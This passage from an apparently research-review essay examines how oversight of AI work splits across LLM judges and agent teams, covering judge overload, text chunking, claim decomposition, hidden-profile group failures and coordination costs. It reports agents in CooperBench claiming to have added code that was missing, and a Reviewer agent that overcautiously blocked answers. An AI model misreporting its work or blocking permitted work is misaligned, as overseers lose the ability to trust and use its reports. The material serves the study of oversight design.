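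Longer evidence produced a very different result. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) put up to five criteria in a call and checked the judgements against human labels. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, accuracy changed only slightly, in both directions. On records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,000 tokens, all six models did worse with four or five criteria per call than with one. GLM-5.1, for example, lost 5 points of balanced accuracy with two criteria and 35 with five. The coding test used only about 170 judgements, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

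Five criteria were too many for these judges, whereas Sonnet 4.6 handled 32 on Stay on Topic, so a capacity measured on one kind of work doesn't transfer to another. Longer evidence makes each extra call more expensive, which favours larger groups of questions. But if the relevant facts are also scattered through the evidence, a judge can handle fewer questions at once, which favours smaller groups. Dividing the questions may therefore be most expensive on the material where developers most need to do it.

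Joint grading seems to affect weaker judges more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that it reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, with larger effects on a model of 3 billion parameters than on one of 20 billion. The smaller model became more likely to accept criteria, particularly in the early and middle parts of the rubric. Akinwande and colleagues' overloaded judges mostly erred in the opposite direction, so a developer can't assume that an overloaded judge will be cautious. Zhang and colleagues took the correct answers for their test from a vote of three stronger models instead of from human experts.

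*Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges on material that includes images and found that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when one call covered all the criteria. This is probably because a judge that has come to prefer one of two responses tends to favour it on every criterion. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, also found that grading each criterion separately was more accurate, but their benchmark is biased towards this result because they discarded every criterion on which four models agreed when grading whole rubrics, and took many of the correct answers from models grading one criterion at a time.

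None of these tests repeats the condition with 116 criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) comes closest, with around 100 criteria in one prompt, and reports that the same model's verdicts were 97% consistent across three runs. But an overloaded judge could make the same mistakes every time, so comparing repeated runs is not a good way to find out whether a call is too long.

### Whether better judges need larger groups

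Becker and Murphy's model predicts that more capable overseers should divide the work more finely, but the clinical results suggest the opposite. Haiku 4.5 did best with one question per call, while Sonnet 4.6 could handle all 22 at once. On the legal tasks, agreement began to fall at about 12 criteria for Sonnet and about 20 for Opus 4.8. If a judge can handle n∗ criteria per call, a rubric of 116 needs about 116/n∗ calls, so raising n∗ from 8 to 32 reduces the number of calls from 15 to four.

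The replication results fit this pattern less well. On Stay on Topic, sharding helped Opus 4.8 more than it helped any of the weaker models, and a single Opus 4.8 judge did worse with 32 criteria than a single Sonnet 4.6 judge did. The researchers measured the benefit of groups of 32 only for Sonnet, and nothing suggests that Opus should get larger groups on this submission. General capability is apparently a poor guide to how many verdicts a model can return reliably in one call.

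Even where better judges can handle larger groups, this doesn't refute Becker and Murphy's reasoning about people. Their prediction depends on workers learning specialties, which the calls in these experiments did not do. Dividing the questions helped by relieving an overloaded judge, which is closer to Bolton and Dewatripont's theory that people delegate only if they have too much to do. Once the judge has capacity for every question, dividing them further only adds rereading.

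The analogy still holds in a weaker form, since the gain from division eventually runs out while the coordination cost keeps growing. But a stronger judge changes the balance differently from a more knowledgeable worker, so a developer who upgrades the judge should measure the best group size again. The old panel may now cost more to run than it needs to, or the new model may need smaller groups than its general ability suggests, as Opus 4.8 did.

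## Experiments that split the evidence

In the last section, every judge could see the whole submission. Recursive schemes usually give each overseer only part of the material, often because the whole is too long for one overseer to read.

### Summarising books from short passages

OpenAI ran an early large test of such a scheme. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure has four steps.

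1. A program cuts the book into passages of roughly 600 tokens, about 200 of them on average.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit.
3. The model summarises these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which leaves about 20.
4. It does the same with groups of up to eight until one summary covers the whole book, usually after two more levels.

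People trained the model by writing summaries for single steps and choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, which was often a set of other summaries. This saved time because a person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single step.

For 40 popular books published in 2020, two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than summaries by people. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up at each level. Their method of judging the steps hid these errors because an accurate summary of a mistaken summary could still score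 well.

Some of the failures came from splitting the book into pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of resentment can also be lost, because each hint is too minor to include in its chapter's summary. Later steps work without the book's text, so they cannot recover it.

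An informal test suggests that much of the loss occurred because the model didn't know what to look for. Wu and colleagues found that the final summaries correctly answered 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts. When they added the question to the prompt at every step, the number rose to 29, so the ordinary summaries must have left out many answers that were in the passages. An overseer looking for a known kind of flaw could use the same method, but would have to run the whole tree again for each kind.

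### Whole texts in one prompt

An average book in OpenAI's experiment had two hundred passages of 600 tokens, or 120,000 tokens in total. By 2024 several models could read 128,000 tokens at once, so they no longer needed the tree to read a book of that length. They did not necessarily read long texts as well as short ones, however.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find values such as the fifth largest number in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% with 1,000 tokens to 33% with 128,000. On the simpler task of looking up a single value, GPT-4o still scored 100% at 128,000 tokens, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100% at 32,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000.

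Newer models probably stay accurate over longer texts. In Wang's small 2026 test of recursion, for example, Kimi K2 labelled entries better without recursion. The length at which splitting starts to help has therefore probably risen since Xu and colleagues' experiments, but their explanation of why it helps does not depend on particular models.

### Three kinds of noise

Xu and colleagues divide the loss from splitting a text into three parts. *Task noise* is the loss that occurs when facts that belong together fall into different chunks, even if the model reads every chunk perfectly. *Model noise* comes from mistakes in reading the chunks, and grows with their length. *Aggregator noise* comes from mistakes in integration. The share of the ideal score that remains is the product of three factors:

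share kept = task factor × aggregator factor × model factor

Suppose the factors are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8. Multiplied together, they give 0.72, so splitting keeps 72% of the ideal score. A single reader loses nothing to cutting or merging, but if the length of the text reduces its score to 50% of the ideal, splitting is better. If the chunks depend on one another more heavily and the task factor falls from 0.95 to 0.6, splitting keeps 46% and the single reader is better.

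The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results on texts of 128,000 tokens, with scores out of 100.

| Task | Whole text | Chunks of 64,000 | Chunks of 16,000 | Chunks of 4,000 | Chunks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 15 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Find the number with a given rank | 9 | 39 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Answer questions about a text | 56 | 41 | 63 | 55 | 44 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 18 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

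Looking up a value has almost no task noise, so nearly any chunk size works. Ranking numbers and answering questions work best with medium-sized chunks. Naming the character depends on how people speak to one another throughout the script, so the task is far from nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and smaller chunks only made the results worse. But the model did poorly at this task even with the whole script, so the drop from 18 to 4 may understate what a better model would lose.

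A weaker model also beat a stronger one on the number-ranking task. GPT-4o scored 33% on the whole list. GPT-4o-mini scored only 11% on the whole list but 55% with chunks of 4,000 tokens, and Llama reached 57% with chunks of 16,000 tokens. This is encouraging for weak overseers, although GPT-4o might have done even better with chunks.

These results also depended on giving the chunk readers the right instructions. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 8 and 20, another contains 5, 9 and 11, and the question is which number is second smallest. If each reader returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 8 and 9 and cannot find the answer, which is 5. A planning model in Xu and colleagues' system solved this by asking each reader for its *two* smallest numbers. Xu and colleagues count the benefit of better instructions as a reduction in aggregator noise, but in this example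 a better manager would not have helped, because the readers drop the 5 before the manager sees anything.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, splitting a text always works better than giving it to a single reader, if the single reader's loss grows faster than the text's length and the loss from splitting does not. The second condition is doubtful for some kinds of oversight. Ten chunks form 45 pairs and a hundred chunks form 4,950, so if a flaw can arise from any two parts of a program, the loss from splitting may grow much faster than the program's length.

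Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens did not reliably help, and it lowered Llama's question-answering score from 63 to 54. An overlap restores links across a boundary but not between distant passages. Choosing a chunk size by testing each one on five documents was more useful. On tasks where model noise dominated, the chosen size matched the best possible score in four of six cases.

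### Cutting a text into claims

Automatic fact-checkers often split a text by claim instead of by length, search for evidence on each claim, and combine the verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared ways of splitting the text. One method, VeriScore, keeps only claims that a search could verify, while another, FActScore, aims for single facts and produces more claims. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance level.

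| Text | Checker | Uncut | VeriScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Chatbot answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Chatbot answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, the finest cut helped the weak checker, AlignScore, by two points and cost the stronger one nine. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A be a checker's accuracy on the whole text, A′ its accuracy on the simpler pieces, e the error from a single search for evidence, and E the combined error from cutting the text and searching many times. Splitting helps if

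A′ × (1 − E) > A × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that improves from 60% on whole texts to 80% on pieces ends up at 68%, compared with 57% without splitting. A strong checker that improves only from 85% to 90% ends up at about 77%, compared with 81% without splitting. Splitting introduces the same errors for both checkers, but it helps the weak one because whole texts are harder for it.

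Hu and colleagues then varied text length and the number of claims separately. They report F1 scores, which are high when a checker accepts most of the supported texts and few of the unsupported ones.

| Number of claims | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 9 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncut) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
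| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Scores are comparable within a column but not across columns, because longer texts were also more likely to contain a false claim. A single sentence scored best when left whole. Longer texts benefited from some splitting, but splitting nine sentences into nine claims scored no better than leaving them whole. This is fairly direct evidence that there is a best amount of splitting and that it depends on the material.

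Part of the loss comes from integration, the step that combines the claims' scores. Hu and colleagues accept a text if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores is above 0.5. If three true claims score 0.9 and a false one scores 0.2, the mean is 0.48 and the system rejects the text. Splitting the true part of the same text into eight claims that each score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.65, and the system accepts the text. The checker judges the false claim equally well both times, but the extra true claims outweigh it.

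Poor cuts account for another part. In one chatbot answer about a fighter aircraft, FActScore extracted the claim that one factor "is its performance in combat situations", but omitted what it was a factor in. When Hu and colleagues used a model to check for such mistakes and redo the cut, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore on chatbot answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. This was slightly higher than its accuracy on whole answers, but required an extra round of model calls.

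Other studies also give little reason to split claims as finely as possible. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking each piece of a claim separately against the same document barely changed GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on single-fact claims. But pieces can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system often accepted multi-part claims because the evidence supported only some of the parts.

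*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved results only when each piece came with evidence matched to it. Splitting could make results worse when every piece came with the evidence for the original claim. This fits Akinwande and colleagues' finding that dividing a single criterion usually lowered agreement with the experts. However, to match the evidence, someone must know beforehand which evidence matters for each piece, and an overseer of unfamiliar work may not.

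### A claim that loses its meaning

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a sentence from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer: "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." A program might split this sentence into two claims.

1. She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships.
2. It was in 1986.

Nobody can check the second claim alone, because it omits what happened in 1986. The program could rewrite it as "The European Athletics Championships took place in 1986", which is easy to check, but the new version leaves out that she won her medal that year. If she had won it at an earlier championships, both claims would be true but the original sentence would be false. A perfect checker would pass both, and no way of combining the two verdicts would reveal the mistake.

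A checker can't tell from the first claim who "she" is, and adding her name may not be enough. If an athlete called Ann Jansson won a medal, evidence about the athlete would seem to confirm a false claim about the footballer. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this. But if the claim also includes her date of birth and club, the checker may reject it even when it is true, because a reliable report of the medal may mention neither.

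Gunjal and Durrett therefore want each claim to contain enough context to have one clear meaning, and as little else as possible. They tested how often two ways of adding context added too much, using articles written to support the original claim but not the extra detail. Human reviewers checked the cases that an automatic checker flagged and confirmed the problem in about 2% of claims with the more restrictive instructions and about 10% with the looser ones. At the average rate of 6%, an answer with 15 claims would have at least one such claim about 60% of the time, if the cases were independent.

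The same problem can arise when a developer divides a program among overseers. An overseer can easily check that the model trains for ten epochs, but whether ten is correct may depend on a setting in another file.

### Groups that must pool their facts

Overseers with different evidence could also talk to one another. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study whether groups of people do this well. In these tasks, each member has some facts the others lack, and the facts everybody has favour the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

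In one task, four agents choose between three places of safety. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

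The first two facts together suggest that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked, which leaves North Hill. But no single fact rules out either of the other places, so an agent has little reason to think its own fact is important.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, scoring 39% after discussion and 60% when each person had all the facts from the start.

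Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated, on 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they agreed on the answer that the shared facts favoured before any agent had mentioned its private ones. Longer discussion did not solve this. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20.

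Larger groups also seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. This bears on β, the rate at which coordination costs grow with team size in Becker and Murphy's model. The evidence is weak, though, because groups of six did better than groups of five, and each group size had its own tasks, with only five to seven tasks for every size except groups of four.

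HiddenBench also exaggerates how badly an ordinary divided review would go. Most of its tasks came from a pool generated by GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues kept only those that agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share. The best remedy, having each agent state everything it knows, would also be less practical in a real review. It is easy when each agent has eight short facts, but if each has read 30,000 tokens of code, repeating all of it would undo the division of work. *Consilience* (2026) argues that somebody must instead manage the discussion, deciding when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop.

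### What overseers have to tell one another

Overseers could save a lot of reading by passing on only a verdict or a probability. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show when this is enough. Suppose three sensors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and the prior probability of a fault is 50%. If two sensors report a fault and one does not, the odds of a fault are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 70%. Whoever combines the reports needs only the probability of a fault from each sensor (70%, 70% and 30%).

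Suppose one agent has seen which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another has seen which one the company delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. Combining the two probabilities gives 50% again, but exchanging the names of the connectors shows whether they match. On 60 fuller problems of this kind, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, and passing on the facts did so in all 60. The two larger models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so their mistakes came from information missing from the messages.

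The same could easily happen in a divided review. One overseer reads which dataset a program trains on, and another reads which dataset it uses for testing. If the datasets are the same, the results are worthless, but each overseer sees nothing wrong and reports a pass.

Asking a question first can keep messages short. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. When the first agent sent its code, the second could reply with the right entry, and both Qwen models that Chu and Shen tested answered all 100 cases correctly. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the limit of 64 tokens per exchange reduced the number of correct answers to 74. A compact format that fit the whole manual into the message eliminated this drop.

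A model can receive a complete message and still answer incorrectly. With a manual of 1,024 entries in the compact format, the larger Qwen model received all the information but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when it could use eight times as many tokens to reason. The errors came entirely from integration, and shortening the messages had shifted some of the work to the model reading them. A smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first gave it no advantage. Weak overseers may therefore need a fixed format for their questions.

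Asking questions also helps only if somebody knows what to ask. An overseer who suspects that the training and test data are the same can ask for the names of both datasets. If nobody suspects this, the person combining the reports will see the names only if the developer required every overseer beforehand to record them.

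## Experiments comparing teams of agents with a single agent

Most experiments on teams of AI agents measure how well the agents do a job, such as fixing a program or analysing a company, and few measure how well they check work. The results may still carry over in part, because overseers who divide a task also have to read the same material several times, tell one another what they found and combine the findings. Some costs arise only in doing the work, such as programmers overwriting each other's code, and overseers who only read the code would avoid them. The experiments also scored results against fixed criteria, a known answer or an automatic test, and overseers of unfamiliar work often have none of these.

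### When agents need to coordinate at all

Agents can get some tasks right without communicating. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) takes a rule for recognising these tasks from distributed computing theory. Under this rule, agents can do without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns an earlier conclusion.

Listing the flaws in a program is usually a monotonic checking task. If one overseer finds that the program stores passwords unencrypted, nothing another overseer finds elsewhere can make that untrue, so a developer can combine their lists. Certifying that the program has *no* flaws is not monotonic, because a single late report of a flaw overturns the certificate. This may require little coordination, since somebody only has to wait for every overseer to report. More is needed when one overseer's verdict depends on what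 another has read, as with the training and test datasets in the last section.

Ju turns the definition into a test for whether agents need to coordinate on a task. They probably do if the parts draw on a shared, limited resource, if somebody must establish that something is absent, if one agent's output can make another's wrong, or if an output's correctness depends on exactly what another agent produced. Sequential steps need only a handoff in the right order, as long as no later agent makes an earlier one revise its work. For example, the task stays monotonic if a reviewer adds notes to a report, but not if the reviewer sends it back for rewriting.

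To illustrate the rule, Ju split each of ten business tasks among three to five agents. In the coordinated runs, an orchestrator model planned the work, passed on results and reconciled conflicts. In the other runs, a program joined the agents' outputs without any review. Three models did every task ten times under both conditions.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Valid results without coordination | Tokens used with coordination, as a multiple |
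|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 4 | 119 of 120 | 2.5 to 4.1 |
| Steps in a fixed order | 2 | 53 of 60 | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| Shared, limited resource | 4 | 0 of 120 | 2.9 to 4.4 |

In one of the shared-resource tasks, five divisions requested money from a $50 million budget, and without coordination their combined requests always exceeded it. Agents that can't see one another's requests have little reason to leave room for them, which makes this result less surprising. Giving each division $10 million at the start would remove the need to coordinate, though some divisions might then get too much and others too little. Whether a task is monotonic therefore depends partly on how it is set up. When Ju reclassified ten tasks under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category.

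One of the tasks with independent parts was a security audit, in which four agents reported on a system's network, applications, data and user identities. All 30 uncoordinated audits were valid, meaning that each report contained at least one finding with a severity rating and a recommendation. This is good evidence that agents can compile such findings separately, but the criterion did not test whether they would notice a weakness arising from two of these layers together.

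Ju also gives a formula for how much an organisation could save by coordinating only where it has to. Suppose that a fraction f of its n tasks need coordination, and that coordinating a task multiplies its cost by c. Coordinating everything costs nc, while coordinating only the tasks that need it costs n(1 − f) + nfc. The avoidable share of the spending is

(1 − f)(c − 1) / c

If 20 of 100 checks need coordination and c is 3, coordinating all of them takes 300 units. Coordinating only those 20 takes 80 + 60 = 140 units, or 53% less. This saving is an upper limit, since few organisations coordinate everything equally. It also depends on knowing which checks need coordination. Coordinating a check unnecessarily only wastes tokens, but failing to coordinate one that needs it can produce a wrong verdict, so a developer who is unsure should usually coordinate.

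### Tasks that gain from a team and tasks that lose

Ju's simulations compare teams that coordinate with teams that do not, and leave out the option of giving the whole task to one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
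- *Centralised* teams have an orchestrator that assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
- *Decentralised* teams have no orchestrator, and all the agents debate with one another.
- *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator, but the agents can also send one another some messages directly.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and task set. They gave teams and single agents the same total token budget, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than a single agent. The table gives each team's average success rate as a percentage change from the single agent's.

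| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
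| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis splits naturally into separate tasks. A single agent went through news and company filings one after the other and ran out of capacity to explore either properly. The centralised team gave regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and business operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

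The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps, each depending on the one before. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The first two agents used tokens on work that was hardly needed.

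Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A reliable agent plausibly leaves less to gain, but the threshold is doubtful because a decentralised team improved on a single agent that completed 63% of the office tasks, and a centralised team did worse than a single agent that completed only 34% of the command-line tasks. With just six sets of tasks, it is hard to tell whether a high starting score or the structure of the task made the difference. In a stricter analysis that allowed for this, the interaction between single-agent success and team size was a tendency rather than a confirmed effect.

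### Two programmers on one codebase

Many real jobs have parts that serve different purposes but involve the same material. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks of this kind, in which two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The agents work in separate copies and can exchange messages, but they cannot see each other's code. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone.

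Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing all the work. The features the agents were asked to build were always compatible, since the researchers had written code that implemented them together.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. This reduced conflicting edits, but pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. The agents mostly used messages to settle who would edit which lines. One pair divided the lines successfully but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

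Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it weren't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent reported that it had added a check to the program, but the check was missing from the merged code, and its partner had no way to verify the report. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions.

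Overseers would avoid the conflicting edits, but broken promises could be worse for them than for programmers, because tests eventually reveal missing code, while nothing may reveal that an overseer skipped a file it claimed to have read. In the successful runs, agents tended to make commitments specific enough to verify, such as exact line numbers. A developer could require each overseer to quote the lines it based its verdict on, so that another overseer can confirm at least part of the work.

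The size of the loss probably depends on the setup. Human programmers can usually read each other's unfinished code, and a developer could easily let overseers see one another's notes. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### How the cost grows with the size of the team

Kim and colleagues also provide a rough estimate of something close to β, the growth rate of coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's model. Across their designs, the total number of turns that a team of n agents took was approximately

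2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

By this formula, doubling a team from three agents to six raises the total number of turns from about 24 to 69, and the number per agent from 8 to 11. β would be about 0.7 if every turn were a coordination cost, but some turns are useful work. The formula also mixes the effects of team size and design. In teams of three, independent agents took 11 turns on average and debating agents took 26, so how agents communicate may affect the number of turns as much as team size does.

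On 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature that had to work, some of this fall would have occurred without any coordination problem. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, all the agents would succeed 69% of the time in a team of two, 57% in a team of three and 47% in a team of four. The larger teams did worse than this, so the extra features alone would not account for the fall.

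The best team size also seems to depend on the model. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents using two Gemini models, the weaker model did best with seven agents. The stronger one gained little beyond five agents with an orchestrator, and peaked at fewer than five when the agents debated. Becker and Murphy's prediction that more capable workers should divide their work more finely fails here, as it did for some of the judges that graded clinical trials.

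### One agent with the same budget

As with panels of judges, a team may do better only because it uses more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) therefore compared one agent with several kinds of team under the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required a chain of facts, each leading to the next. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

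| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Subtasks in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. Debate nearly matched it when tokens were plentiful, but neither way of splitting the question did.

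Tran and Kiela explain this with a short argument. Let C be everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team write from it. Splitting the task can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Someone with C could always write the same messages and answer from them, so the lowest possible error rate with C is no higher than with M.

The argument depends on the single agent making full use of what it reads. To see what happens when it can't, the researchers damaged the text given to one of the models. The single agent still did better than a team that worked through subtasks in sequence when 30% of the words were replaced at random, but the team did better when 70% were replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences made both perform worse, but the single agent still did better than the team.

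These results are compatible with Akinwande and colleagues' finding that a panel could beat one judge with the same total budget. Every judge in that panel read the entire submission, so no information was lost in messages. The panel also had to return 116 verdicts, while each question here needs only one answer. Tran and Kiela's argument therefore counts against dividing the evidence when one overseer could have read it all reliably, but has little bearing on dividing a long list of questions.

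The single agent and the team also succeeded on some different questions, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a team working in sequence, while both arrangements failed on 714. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes away from the question. A developer who can run two reviews might learn more from using both arrangements than from repeating the better one, if there is a way to settle disagreements between them.

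### A coordinator that used under 1% of the tokens

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automated research in which coordination added very little overhead. Its agents try to improve a program, for example by making it run in fewer processor cycles, over runs of up to a billion tokens. A model called the Advisor reads a summary of what the agents have tried and assigns a specific experiment to each of several Workers. A Worker sees only the task, its assignment, its own best version so far and its latest results. An ordinary program stores the results and prepares what each agent will read, so no agent keeps its conversation from one session to the next.

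The Advisor used 0.24% to 0.51% of the tokens and accounted for 1.2% to 2.3% of the cost of running the models. In a rival system, the coordinator used 8.4% to 10.7% of the tokens, largely because it kept one long conversation going and had to reprocess it. In one run, the coordinator's calls averaged 99,000 input tokens, compared with about 8,000 at the start of a fresh session.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and continued from the same saved state. When Workers had no specific assignments, further progress fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and starting point, and they sometimes built the same feature. Letting the Workers read everybody's results and programs also slowed them down. In a full run with this change, the final program needed 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for the complete system.

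Here, each Worker could run its experiment without knowing about the others, and a measured score showed which had worked best. In the hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, nobody could find the answer without combining the facts.

Dividing the work did not always reduce its quality. On the task of saving processor cycles, one Worker and 15 Workers with the same total budget achieved results within two cycles of each other, but the single Worker took 98 hours and the 15 Workers took 15. On four software projects, the best number of Workers ranged from one to seven, though each of these results comes from a single run.

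The Advisor's small share understates the full overhead of coordination, because it leaves out the tokens Workers use to reread the task and the computation for scoring their programs. More importantly, every task had an automatic evaluator, so the Advisor never had to decide whether a Worker's claim of success was true. Overseers do have to decide this, and developers would need them much less if the work under review had a reliable automatic test.

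### Checking inside the team

Some of these teams contain an agent that checks the others, so they provide the evidence closest to oversight. Kim and colleagues estimated that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. This makes sense because nobody compared the independent agents' outputs, while an orchestrator could stop a mistake before it reached the final answer.

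The figure of 17.2 measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in records of the runs. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a failure rate only about 1.2 times as high. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, although they took nearly four times as many turns. So on average, the orchestrator's checking did little more than make up for the disadvantages of working as a team.

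Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested what happens when the agents in a team have no roles. They started with a common design in which a Planner breaks down a problem, an Executor solves it and a Reviewer decides whether to approve the answer. They then gave all three agents the same general instruction and kept the number of calls the same. On competition mathematics, all three produced their own answers in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% when they had roles. The team's first submitted answer was no less accurate without roles. This supports the earlier doubt about applying Becker and Murphy's gain from specialisation to copies of one model.

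The roles did affect how often teams recovered from a mistake. An outside evaluator knew the correct answer and gave a hint after each wrong submission, but the team could submit an answer only if the Reviewer approved it. With gemma-4, teams with roles recovered from 22% of wrong first answers, compared with 61% for teams without roles. The Reviewer was often too reluctant to approve anything. In 84 of the 316 cases that teams with roles got wrong at first, they never submitted an answer. When the researchers kept the roles but submitted an answer in every round, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of 400 problems. They ran this test once, with one model.

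A cautious Reviewer is useful if consulting the evaluator is expensive, as it would be with a human expert. But Yang and colleagues found that this caution brought no gain in first-answer accuracy. In a panel of overseers, a weak judge that decides which cases reach a person could do similar damage by holding back those where the person's help would matter most. It would be safer for the weak judge to give only its opinion, and for a separate rule that includes some random selection to decide which cases the person sees.

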